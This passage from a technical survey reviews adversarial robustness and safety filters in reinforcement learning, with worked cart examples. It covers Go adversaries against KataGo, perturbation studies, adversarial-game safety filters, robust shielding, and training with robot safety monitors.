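The two figures for nine rounds come from different adversaries. The one that won 81% of games was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, but it won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. The one that won 42% was trained with 26% of the defended program's computing power. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

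During the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games. The next adversary then won by changing the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. People who know the trick find all these variations about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned the particular shapes it trained on but not the general principle.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending a Go program against a fixed attack takes little computing power, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence over their nine rounds.

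Go should be an easy case for the defender, because the program is far stronger than any human, the adversary can make only legal moves, and playing robustly doesn't require playing worse. But the adversary has a whole game in which to set up an unusual position. An adversary that can only shift a sensor reading by a small ε has much less freedom, so the Go results don't show that training against small sensor errors must fail.

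The same pattern has appeared elsewhere. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adversarial training of a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers cut one attacker's success rate from 91% to 16%, but a newly trained attacker found a different weak point. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attack and defence software for a driving system and a humanoid robot adapted to each other over eight generations. New attacks defeated earlier defences and the defences sometimes recovered, but some failures persisted. Each system had only one such run. There is some contrary evidence from language models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), training against varied attackers improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

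### Brightness, blur and other natural changes

A policy may also meet changes not designed to harm it, such as a brighter image or a slightly tilted camera. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that adversarial training can make policies less robust to such changes. She compared ordinary agents for two Atari games, BankHeist and Pong, with agents that used either Zhang and colleagues' regulariser or RADIAL, which limits how far a disturbance can change the agent's estimates of its actions. Korkmaz calls both methods adversarial training, although neither has the agent act on false readings.

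She changed the brightness and contrast of the images, blurred, rotated or shifted them, altered their perspective, or added compression errors. She measured the impact on a scale from 0, for no effect, to 1, for the lowest possible score. At the strengths in her main comparison, every change had an impact of at least 0.96 on the ordinary agents. Nearly all the agents failed, so the results could not show which was more robust. The clearest difference favoured the regularised agent in BankHeist, where blurring the images had an impact of 0.003 on it and 0.983 on the ordinary agent.

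Her evidence comes from tests in which she varied the strength of each change. When she added between 3.1 and 20 to the value of every pixel, the defended agent failed almost completely, while the ordinary agent's performance hardly dropped. The defended agents were also less robust to rotation, contrast and compression errors across a wide range of strengths.

Adversarial disturbances mostly alter fine detail, whereas a change in brightness affects the whole image. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training therefore concentrates on fine detail, which could leave a policy more exposed to broad changes. Her measurements confirm that the changes differ in this way but don't test whether the difference causes the failures.

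*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replies that these changes do reveal brittleness but are not as subtle as Korkmaz claims. People can easily see a rotation of 3 degrees in Pong, for example. The altered images also look unlike the training images, so a defence that checks for unusual inputs is more likely to catch them. The changes also don't alter the facts of the game, such as the distance between ball and paddle. This reply matters if the concern is a hidden attack, but a visible change can do just as much harm if the concern is a camera that someone has knocked out of position.

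A designer can include expected changes in training, but this works only for changes the designer thinks of. In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024), altering the training data made agents more robust to changed conditions than a risk-averse objective did. Resistance to attacks also seems partly separate from resistance to natural changes. Schott and colleagues cite image-recognition research in which transformers coped better than older networks with natural changes but no better with adversarial ones.

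Korkmaz went further in a 2024 paper titled *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, which summarises earlier experiments. In one, Korkmaz calculated disturbances for an ordinary agent and applied them to a regularised one. On Pong, these disturbances reduced the regularised agent's score to the minimum, while random noise lowered it by about 2% of the possible range. This is good evidence that the regularised agent was not robust. The paper's conclusion about safety has less support because the experiments measured game scores, not safety.

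In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) responded to these doubts by trying to detect harmful inputs instead of training the policy to withstand them.

### What a fair test needs

A tester should build the attack after the policy is finished and adapt it to the defence. Even then, a failed attack is weak evidence that the policy is safe. When Fan and colleagues attacked two CarRun policies using each policy's own recordings, the costs were only 4.9 and 0.0. Attacks that used recordings of another policy for the same task produced costs of 102 and 130. Both policies were vulnerable, but the first attacks had not learned what a violation looked like. Testers should therefore try several attacks, including random noise and one with full access to the policy, and report the highest resulting cost.

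Evaluations should also report what the attack required. Tseng and colleagues measure how much computing power it takes to train a winning adversary, and whether the program can defend itself by computing for longer. These measures can show that a defence has made attacks require more computing power even if it hasn't stopped them. For policies that work from sensor readings, evaluations should give the perturbation budget (ε) used in both training and testing. A policy that fails at ε = 0.10 after training at 0.10 has a more serious problem than one that fails there after training at 0.02.

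Comparing training methods requires several training runs of each. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 comparison used 21 runs per method, while Fan and colleagues' defence study used one. A policy with no violations in 50 independent test episodes could still have a true violation rate as high as about 6%, because a policy with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. The wheeled robot's five failure-free runs under random noise are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

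For each attack, the results should include the safety cost, the return, the share of episodes that end early and the number of violations per step, with separate figures for the worst episodes. The tester also needs the same figures without an attack, since a defence that stops the machine from doing its job will look very safe. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* used such controls for its humanoid robot, with separate runs for the defence alone and the attack alone. It excluded from the scoring any attack that didn't disrupt the undefended robot, so harmless attacks didn't inflate the defence's score.

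## Monitors built with an adversary

Engineers can also use an adversary to build a monitor that steps in early enough even when conditions are bad.

Suppose the cart's brakes should slow it by 1 m/s every second but may deliver as little as 0.75. At 4 m/s, the cart may need 10.7 m to stop rather than 8 m. A monitor designed for full braking starts to brake 8 m from the wall, and if the brakes are at their weakest, the cart hits the wall at 2 m/s. A robust monitor must start braking at least 10.7 m from the wall. A formula gives this distance for the cart, but nobody has such a formula for a walking robot, so researchers train an adversary to search for the worst conditions.

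### A game over the safety margin

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) describes a method that several later filters build on. The designer chooses a safety margin h(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a perturbation budget, such as the range of braking forces. Two policies then play against each other in a simulator, without regard to the robot's task. The fallback policy chooses actions u to preserve the margin, and the disturbance policy chooses disturbances w to eliminate it.

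A critic learns how the game will end. In its exact form, it satisfies

Q(x, u, w) = min{h(x), V(x′)}, where V(x) = max_u min_w Q(x, u, w)

and x′ is the next state. As in Li and colleagues' method, V(x) is the margin that the robot can guarantee against the worst disturbances, but Hsu and colleagues use it to build a monitor. For the cart, h is the distance to the wall and V is that distance minus v²/1.5. At 12 m and 4 m/s, V is about 1.3 m.

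Training follows the usual adversarial loop, except that the fallback policy learns to raise the critic's estimate and the disturbance policy learns to lower it. The algorithm also plays saved versions of both policies against each other, ranks them, and keeps the most effective ones. Hsu and colleagues call this ranking a leaderboard in their poster. The leaderboard should help against the cycling described earlier, because a fallback policy that beats only the newest adversary will lose to older ones.

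Exact methods calculate V on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, put the practical limit at five or six variables. They say an accurate model needs 12 for a drone and 30 to 50 for a walking robot.

### Checking the fallback against every disturbance

The critic and the fallback policy could serve as a monitor without further work, as in Recovery RL. But both are neural networks and may be wrong in some states, so Hsu and colleagues check the fallback policy's plan each time. Before the robot carries out a proposed action, their filter

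- simulates the action for one step, followed by the fallback policy;
- computes a region that contains every state the robot could reach on this path under any permitted disturbance;
- enlarges the region by the size of the robot and checks it for collisions.

If there are none, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it follows the fallback plan that passed the check one step earlier. The robot therefore always has a verified plan, provided it started with one. A poor fallback policy makes the filter reject more actions, but the filter can approve an unsafe action only if the model or the disturbance range is wrong.

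Hsu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough that they could also calculate the exact solution. The filter had no violations under the worst disturbances from that solution. When they used the learned networks without the check, the car was usually safe but sometimes failed.

The check makes the filter cautious. Nguyen and colleagues cite a race car result in which the filter overrode the task policy about five times as often as a filter based on the exact solution. This happens because the computed region has to contain every possible outcome, and in practice it also contains states the car could never reach.

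### Simulating one match

To avoid this caution, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the region with a single simulated match. Their gameplay filter simulates the proposed action, then runs the fallback policy against the learned disturbance policy. If the fallback policy loses, the filter blocks the action.

To win, the robot must reach a known safe condition, such as a stable stance, within H steps and without failing on the way. The score is

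max_τ min{ℓ(x_τ), min_{s≤τ} h(x_s)},

where τ is a step of the match, s runs over the steps up to τ, and ℓ is zero or more once the robot is in the stable stance. A negative score is a loss. A simple controller can hold the stance indefinitely, so winning a short match is enough to show that the robot can stay safe afterwards.

One match is enough in theory because a strategy that beats the worst opponent also beats every other. In practice, the disturbance policy is a neural network that may not have found the worst disturbance. Suppose the cart's braking can fall to 0.75 m/s², but the disturbance policy has only learned to reduce it to 0.8 m/s². The filter then calculates a stopping distance of 10 m and may let the cart coast to within 10 m of the wall. If the brakes deliver only 0.75 m/s², the cart hits the wall at 1 m/s. The region in the earlier filter would have included this outcome.

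Nguyen and colleagues tested the gameplay filter on two models of four-legged robot, using a simulator with 36 state variables and 12 controls. They pulled on the real robots and made them walk over terrain missing from the simulator, without training the filter further. They report that the filter withstood large disturbances and restricted the robots less than robust filters usually do. These trials tested the transfer from simulation to a real machine well, but pulling on a robot is not a systematic search for the force most likely to topple it.

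The quality of the disturbance policy depends on how it was trained. The usual training updates each network as if the others were fixed, even though the critic's estimates depend on how both policies behave and the policies change in response to the critic. *MAGICS* (2024) includes this dependence in the updates and proves that training converges locally to an equilibrium of the game, meaning that it settles if it starts close enough to one, but a very different disturbance could still do more harm.

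### A filter that intervenes by degrees

Switching to the fallback policy at the last moment leaves little room for error. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the critic to build a barrier filter, which corrects the task policy earlier and more gently. At each step, the filter solves

min ‖u − u_task‖² subject to min_w Q(x, u, w) ≥ β(V(x)).

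Here β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r that sets how much of the margin must remain after one step. The robust Q-CBF filter needs only the critic, not the equations for the robot's motion that the barrier filters described earlier need, so engineers can train it on a simulator whose equations they can't inspect.

If Q and V are exact, the filter always has a solution and keeps the robot safe. The best fallback action satisfies min_w Q = V(x), which is at least β(V(x)), so at least one action meets the constraint. Any action that meets it leads to a state with V(x′) ≥ β(V(x)) ≥ 0, where the same argument applies.

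Suppose the cart's filter runs ten times a second with β(r) = 0.8r. At 12 m and 4 m/s, V is 1.33 m, so V must be at least 1.07 m after the next step. If the cart coasts for a tenth of a second, V falls to 0.93 m. A switching filter would allow this because V is still positive, but the barrier filter requires about a third of full braking.

### Why the filter needs another disturbance policy

Checking the constraint requires a search for the worst disturbance, which would take too long to repeat for every candidate action. The filter therefore uses a disturbance network to estimate the worst disturbance and evaluates Q with that estimate.

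The disturbance policy from the original game is unsuitable for this because it learned to defeat only the final fallback policy, and the filter considers many actions that policy would never take. For some of those actions, the disturbance policy may choose a harmless disturbance, which makes an unsafe action look safe. The filter looks for the acceptable action closest to the task policy's proposal, so it may well select one of these wrongly accepted actions.

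Oh and colleagues therefore train another disturbance policy while keeping the critic fixed. This policy receives the state and the action, and learns to choose the disturbance that lowers Q the most. The actions come from fallback policies saved at different stages of several training runs, so the disturbance policy trains on both good and bad ones.

They prove that if the new policy is a local optimum, an action that passes the check against that policy also passes against similar disturbance policies. The proof does not cover very different disturbances or errors in the critic. Oh and colleagues suggest additional checks for critic errors, including the gameplay filter's simulated matches.

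They first tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 60 degrees of upright. The filter protected a set of states almost as large as the exact safe set and much larger than the sets protected by two hand-designed barrier functions. They then calculated the worst disturbance against each finished filter and ran 20 trials from near the edge of the set that each filter protected. All three filters kept the pendulum safe in every trial.

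Their other test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The adversary could push any point on its body in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons, and a trial failed if a corner of the body came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials per method, the robot stayed safe in 16% of trials with no filter, 38% with a switching filter and 100% with the new filter. The switching filter also made the robot alternate abruptly between two policies, which often kept it from moving forward. Oh and colleagues attribute the switching filter's failures to errors in the learned networks, which its late intervention made worse.

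The robot's adversary was the same disturbance policy that the new filter used to make its predictions, so the filter knew in advance how the adversary would push in response to each action. The pendulum test was stricter in this respect, because its adversary was recalculated for each filter. Testing the robot against a newly trained adversary, like those that defeated the Go programs, would show whether the filter can still achieve 100%. The comparison also changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the robot's improvement came from gentler intervention and how much from the extra disturbance policy.

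### Disturbances in a learned world model

All the filters above need a simulator with physical quantities that an adversary can disturb, such as force or friction. A robot that works from camera images may have only a world model, which compresses each image into numbers. A designer can limit a push to 50 newtons, but there is no obvious limit for a change to those numbers. A small change might make them describe something physically impossible, such as a block falling sideways.

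*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) lets the adversary change the world model's predictions within two limits. The altered prediction must stay close to the original, by the same distance measure used to train the world model, and it must resemble states in the training data. The paper sets both limits by conformal prediction on held-out recordings. For the first limit, it takes the largest difference between prediction and observation in each recording and chooses a limit that covers, for example, 99% of these values.

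The adversary then learns to choose the most harmful prediction within the limits, while a fallback policy learns to stay safe despite it. Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee about the first limit, assuming new runs resemble the held-back ones. It does not guarantee that the adversary will find the worst prediction within the limits.

In a simulated driving test, an unseen disturbance could push the car off course by up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. A filter that relied on the average prediction classified 34% of unsafe states as safe. The new filter reduced this to 7% and wrongly rejected only 2% of safe states. Without the check against training data, it rejected 76% of safe states, because the adversary could generate crashes that would never happen. Doubling the distance limit caused it to reject 73%.

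Seo and Bajcsy also tested a simulated robot arm that had to tilt one block so that another slid off onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot had no information about them. The table shows the share of 2,000 runs that succeeded and the share that failed. The rest ran out of time.

| Filter | Reward-trained policy: success / failure | Imitation-trained policy: success / failure |
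|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 54% | 55% / 42% |
| Average prediction | 45% / 54% | 56% / 40% |
| Worst of several random predictions | 46% / 50% | 46% / 48% |
| Adversary without the training-data check | 0% / 43% | 0% / 11% |
| Adversary with both limits | 73% / 19% | 63% / 24% |

The adversary did better than random predictions because they rarely include the most harmful outcome when so many are possible. But an adversary that could also predict impossible outcomes made the filter useless, because the robot never finished its task.

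The filter with both limits did less well when Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physical conditions. It reduced failures from 47% to 11% but raised successes only from 33% to 34%, because it mostly turned failures into unfinished attempts. On a real robot arm that served a fried egg from a spatula, it reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

### Learning to be unsafe first

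In all these games, the adversary disturbs a robot that another policy controls. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the adversary full control of the robot. Their method, AdvEx-RL, first trains this adversary to break the safety rules as often and as soon as it can. The adversary's critic then becomes the shield, which rejects an action a in state s if

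Q_adv(s, a) > T,

where T is a threshold that the designer tunes for each environment. When the shield rejects an action, a separate safety policy takes over.

The safety policy learns to behave as differently from the adversary as possible, but it can do so and still be dangerous. For example, if the adversary always turns left into a wall, the safety policy could turn right into another wall. Rahman and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that favours actions with a low estimated safety cost. They train the safety policy from states that the adversary, the task policy or random actions have reached, so that it learns to recover from dangerous situations.

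The adversary's critic evaluates the current action as if the most harmful behaviour will follow it, unlike a shield's risk table or an ordinary safety critic. It therefore measures how soon the agent could cause a violation, which may differ from whether the agent can still avoid one.

Suppose the cart can also accelerate at 1 m/s². A driver trying to crash would need 1.4 seconds from a standstill 1 m from the wall, and about 1.5 seconds from 7 m away if the cart were already moving toward it at 4 m/s. Because the critic discounts later costs, it rates the stationary cart as slightly more dangerous, even though that cart can stay where it is and the moving one can no longer stop in time. Any threshold that catches the moving cart therefore also blocks the stationary one.

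Rahman and colleagues prove that moving further from the adversary's behaviour reduces the probability of a violation, under three assumptions: a state next to an unsafe one must carry some risk of a violation, the adversary must be optimal and have explored the environment sufficiently, and every state must have at least one action that can lead to a safe neighbouring state. However, a trained network is unlikely to be optimal, and the moving cart in the example violates the third assumption because it has no safe action left.

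### How AdvEx-RL performed

Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL on three simulated navigation tasks and several from the Safety Gym benchmark, against seven other methods, including Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic and a version of Recovery RL. Without disturbances, the other methods were safe. When Rahman and colleagues replaced a growing share of the agent's actions with random or harmful ones, the safety of most methods fell sharply. AdvEx-RL's safety score stayed above 75%, even when the environment varied ten times as much as in training. Recovery RL generally came second.

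An episode without a violation scores 100%, and any other episode scores the share of its maximum length that passed before the violation. An agent that crashed three quarters of the way through every episode would therefore score 75%. The score is useful for comparing the methods, but a score of 75% doesn't mean that 75% of runs were safe.

Having two policies creates a risk of deadlock. The safety policy may move the robot away from an obstacle and the task policy may then drive it straight back, so the robot goes back and forth without finishing its task. Rahman and colleagues found no such loops in 100,000 test episodes under different rates of attack, but they searched only 20 steps ahead and could have missed longer loops. They add that a deadlock may be acceptable for an expensive robot if a human can rescue it.

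### Computing the worst case from data

A learned adversary can miss the worst case without anyone noticing. For problems with finitely many states, an algorithm can calculate the worst case instead. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this for environments whose probabilities the designer does not know.

The first step is to try every action in every state many times, usually in a simulator, and count the outcomes. The robust shield uses these counts to calculate an interval for each outcome's probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence, whereas a simple shield would treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The intervals define a robust Markov decision process, in which an adversary may pick any probabilities that the intervals allow.

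In the earlier drone example, the wind blew the drone off course in 5% of moves, and flying east carried a risk of about 0.048. Suppose the designer doesn't know this rate and records 100 attempts at each move, with gusts in 5 of them. The 95% interval for the probability of a gust then runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The adversary can choose 1.6% for the move east, so that the drone almost certainly ends up beside the building, and 11.3% for the next move. The worst-case risk is 0.984 × 0.113, or about 0.11. After 10,000 attempts at each move with the same share of gusts, the worst-case risk falls to about 0.052. If the limit is 0.06, the shield blocks the move east after 100 attempts but allows it after 10,000.

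The intervals have to be wider than this in practice, because the guarantee requires all of them to be correct at once. With 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong.

Sampling also can't prove that an outcome that has never occurred is impossible. The designer must either know in advance which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for each. If the minimum is 1% and the lower bounds of the observed outcomes' probability intervals add up to more than 99%, there can't be another outcome, because the total would exceed 100%.

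### The robust Bellman operator and the violation budget

Let R(s) be an upper bound on the probability of a violation from state s. The robust Bellman operator B updates this bound:

(BR)(s) = 1, if s breaks the rule;

(BR)(s) = min_a max_P Σ P(s′) · R(s′), otherwise.

The minimum is over the agent's actions, and the maximum is over the probabilities P that the intervals allow for each action. The algorithm computes a bound R such that (BR)(s) ≤ R(s) in every state. An agent that acts as safely as possible from state s then has at most probability R(s) of a violation, whatever the true probabilities within the intervals.

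The shield uses R to manage a violation budget b, the probability of a violation that the policy may still spend. It starts at the designer's limit p. When the policy chooses an action, it also divides its budget among the possible next states, giving each state at least R(s′). The shield allows the choice if

max_P Σ P(s′) · b(s′) ≤ b.

If the policy chooses at random between several actions, only the average over them has to satisfy this limit.

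The budget prevents small risks from adding up, as they can under an ordinary shield. In the earlier example, action B had a 0.1 risk of a violation each time, and the limit for the whole run was 0.1. Taking B once uses up the whole budget, because a state that breaks the rule always needs a budget of 1 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If B causes no violation, the next state's budget is zero, and the policy must take the harmless action from then on. With a starting budget of 0.19, the policy could take B twice.

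The expected budget never rises, and a violation always has a budget of 1, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the starting budget. Every policy that obeys the shield is therefore guaranteed to stay within the limit, both during and after training, if the intervals contain the true probabilities. With the usual setting, they do so with a probability of at least 95%.

The shield also avoids unnecessary restrictions. If R is exact, any policy that is safe under all the permitted probabilities has an equivalent that the shield allows. Heck and colleagues proved that a shield must interfere with some safe policies if it observes only the actions they take. This shield avoids that problem because it also requires the policy to declare how it will divide its budget. In their five-state example, a policy that plans to take the harmful action in only one of the two states can give that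 state the whole budget, and the shield then blocks the harmful action in the other.

If the shield works on a simplified model, the second guarantee also assumes that the full record of a run can be reconstructed from the simplified one. In PAC-MAN, for example, the player's path shows which dots remain, so a shield can ignore the dots.

### Experiments with estimated probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports tests on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and PAC-MAN, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The experiments compared the robust shield with a shield that used the true probabilities and one that used the observed frequencies.

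The robust shield met the required safety level whenever the data were sufficient to build it. The shield based on observed frequencies often earned more reward but frequently fell below the required level with small or moderate samples. With too few samples on a slippery version of PAC-MAN, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield could meet the required level. As the samples increased, the robust shield allowed more actions, and its reward approached that of the shield with perfect knowledge.

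Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. Fifteen episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 18%, so the experiments alone could not confirm a strict limit. The main evidence for safety is the proof, and a learned adversary provides no such proof.

The proof depends on where the samples come from. Sampling every action in every state means taking dangerous ones, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. If the samples come from a simulator in which the brakes always deliver at least 1 m/s², the intervals will describe that simulator accurately, but the shield will let a cart with weaker brakes get too close to the wall.

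## Training a policy with the monitor switched on

Engineers can add a monitor to a finished policy or run it from the start of training. During training, the monitor prevents accidents, but the policy then misses the experience that would teach it to avoid them.

Suppose the cart earns reward for speed and trains with a monitor that brakes at the last safe moment, which is 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s. A policy that never brakes still stops in time because the monitor brakes for it, and it earns slightly more than a policy that starts to brake at 9 m. Training therefore favours the policy that never brakes, which would drive the cart into the wall at full speed without the monitor. Such a policy depends on the monitor, meaning it is safe and successful only while the monitor is on.

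### What the algorithm records after an intervention

When the monitor replaces an action, the designer has to decide what the learning algorithm records. Hamilton and colleagues describe four options. Suppose the cart is 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the policy proposes to coast, and the monitor brakes for a tenth of a second instead. The algorithm can record

- the proposed action with the actual result, as if coasting had slowed the cart to 3.9 m/s;
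- the same step with a penalty subtracted from the reward, which makes coasting at this point less attractive;
- the corrected action, so that the record correctly links braking to the lower speed but contains no evidence that coasting was dangerous;
- two steps, one with the braking that took place and one with an estimate of what coasting would have done.

The last option is the Neural Simplex Architecture. Its designers used it to retrain an existing policy, but Hamilton and colleagues think it could also train one from scratch. An implicit monitor already simulates each proposed action, so it can supply the estimate with little extra computation. In the example, the estimate would place the cart 7.6 m from the wall, still moving at 4 m/s. The crash would come almost two seconds later, so this record would discourage coasting only if the estimated reward includes a penalty or the algorithm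 already assigns that state a low value. The method also requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. Hamilton and colleagues left testing the method to future work.

### 880 agents, tested with and without a monitor

Hamilton and colleagues compared the first three options with unmonitored training, both with and without a penalty for breaking a safety rule. They trained 880 agents, ten for each combination of task, algorithm, monitor and training method. Half of the comparison used PPO, which learns from its current policy's actions, and the rest used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. They tested the finished policies with the monitor on and with it off.

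In the main task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and must come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Arriving faster counts as a crash. The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. The table shows the results for PPO in two dimensions with an implicit simplex monitor, which hands control to a fallback policy when its simulation predicts a violation.

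| Training method | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Violations per episode, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Monitor, corrected actions | 2% | 0% | 90 |

When agents trained with the monitor and no penalty, they docked in 92% of tests with the monitor on and 34% with it off. Hamilton and colleagues treat such a drop as a sign of dependence on the monitor. But agents that had never trained with a monitor showed a similar drop, from 73% to 27%, so the drop alone does not prove that training with the monitor made the policy worse. The monitor protected the spacecraft during training but did not teach the policy to obey the speed limit. Neither group lost reward during training for exceeding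 the limit, and both exceeded it about equally often with the monitor off.

A penalty for interventions did not solve the problem in two dimensions, but in three dimensions, with the same type of monitor, penalised agents docked in 89% of tests with the monitor and 92% without it. The size of the penalties may explain the difference. Each intervention reduced the return by 0.001, so the 108 interventions in an average two-dimensional episode reduced it by only about 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. The penalty for exceeding the speed limit was at least 0.1 per step, but in two dimensions the monitor kept the spacecraft within the limit, so the agents never received that penalty. In three dimensions, agents trained without the intervention penalty had an average return of −33 when tested with the monitor on. Failed dockings and interventions could explain only a few points of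 that, so the monitor must have let the spacecraft exceed the limit. The penalised agents in three dimensions may therefore have learned mainly from the speed penalty. Hamilton and colleagues did not test penalties of different sizes.

In a simpler task, the agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. When the algorithm recorded the proposed actions, PPO agents trained with the monitor succeeded in every test, both with and without it, whether or not training had penalized interventions. The reward was highest when the pendulum was upright, so the agents could learn to stay safe from the reward alone.

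Training PPO on corrected actions worked badly even on the pendulum. These agents kept the pendulum within bounds for all 200 steps with the monitor but for only 65 steps on average without it, so they depended on the monitor. In two-dimensional docking, an explicit simplex monitor, which uses a safe set computed in advance, replaced the action on practically every step. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the interventions kept the policy from exploring. Another likely cause is that PPO's updates are designed for actions that the policy chose, and the policy might almost never choose the corrected ones.

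Agents trained with an explicit simplex monitor and a penalty did better. In two dimensions, they docked in 89% of tests without the monitor, compared with 68% for agents trained with a penalty alone. Hamilton and colleagues recommend this type of monitor for training because it intervenes only at the last moment, leaving the agent freer to explore. However, the difference in docking rates could be due to chance. Across the four sets of two-dimensional experiments, agents trained with a penalty alone docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of tests without a monitor, even though the type of monitor should not affect agents that are trained and tested without one.

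Overall, Hamilton and colleagues found that training with penalties and no monitor was the most effective method. Agents trained this way experience each violation and lose reward for it, and their training conditions match those of the test without a monitor. However, this method requires agents to violate the safety rules during training in order to learn them.

The ranking also depends on judging policies with the monitor off. If the monitor stays on, the table gives little reason to prefer the penalty. Agents trained with the monitor and no penalty docked about as often as those trained with a penalty alone, and took about 480 steps instead of 710. Relying on the monitor is a problem mainly if it might fail or be absent.

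The docking experiments provide little evidence about off-policy algorithms. SAC docked in at most 6% of the two-dimensional tests under any training method, and the task's designers had chosen its rewards with PPO in mind.

### Reducing interventions without a penalty

Even when a monitor stays on permanently, frequent interventions can make a machine unpleasant to work with. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) studies robots whose fallback is an emergency stop. As in Hsu and colleagues' filter, the robot takes each short control step only if it has a verified fallback plan. Here, the plan is a stop that avoids a collision wherever the people and objects around the robot might move. The stop is safe but abrupt, and the robot may need time to recover from it.

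A fixed penalty for each intervention was hard to tune. On a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the monitor intervened. A penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid interventions so strongly that it performed much worse at its task.

Thumm and colleagues therefore check further ahead. Each of the policy's actions lasts several control steps, so they test the whole action, followed by a stop, before the robot begins it. If the test predicts a possible collision, one method, proactive replacement, draws random actions until one passes, up to a fixed number of attempts. If none passes, it uses a neutral action, such as a command of zero. The other method, proactive projection, finds the longest collision-free part of the straight line from the robot's current position to its intended one, and uses it to choose a safer target. The original monitor keeps running, so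 a poor substitute action cannot cause an accident as long as the monitor's assumptions hold.

Thumm and colleagues report no safety violations and few emergency stops on the Safety Gym benchmark and on a task in which a robot arm works near a person. Stops may be rare because the additional check corrects dangerous actions earlier, rather than because the policy proposes fewer of them. A policy could come to depend on that check too.

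### A filter in the environment or in the policy

A projection filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which can leave the policy with no indication of how to improve. Suppose the cart is 10 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, and the filter requires a braking rate of at least 0.5. Whether the policy proposes 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, the cart brakes at 0.5 and earns the same reward. If 0.7 would earn the most, a policy that proposes 0.2 gets no sign that it should brake harder. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing and show that its effect depends on where the designer places the filter.

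The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment. The critic then learns the value of each proposed action, including the filter's effect on it. A perfect critic would give every proposal below 0.5 the same value, so the policy would have no gradient to follow there, though errors in a real critic may happen to create one.

Alternatively, the filter can be the last layer of the policy network. Write π_θ(x) for the action that the network proposes in state x with weights θ, and Φ for the filter. The algorithm calculates how a change in the weights affects the final action by the chain rule:

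∇_θ Φ(π_θ(x)) = ∇_u Φ · ∇_θ π_θ(x).

For the cart, Φ(u) is the larger of u and 0.5, so its slope ∇_u Φ is zero whenever the policy proposes less than 0.5. The update is then zero too, however accurate the critic is. With several controls, the update loses only the part that points straight at the edge of the safe set, so the policy can still learn to move along the edge.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best possible return is the same for both placements. For some algorithms, training is also identical. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), for instance, samples its actions at random and learns only the values of states, so it makes the same updates either way. The placements can lead to different results for algorithms with deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

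A common remedy for a filter in the environment is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

w · ‖u − Φ(u)‖²,

where w sets the weight. With w = 1, proposals of 0.2 and 0.4 cost the cart 0.09 and 0.01, so the policy learns in which direction to move. A fixed penalty would charge the same for both. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including tests on a real quadrotor, in which proportional penalties often did better than fixed ones or none.

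If the filter is inside the policy, a penalty on the reward cannot restore the missing part of the update. Designers can instead add the size of the correction to the training loss, but this moves the cart's policy only to 0.5, not to 0.7. The added term also ignores later corrections that an action will make necessary. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the total of future penalties and can guide the policy into the interior of the safe set.

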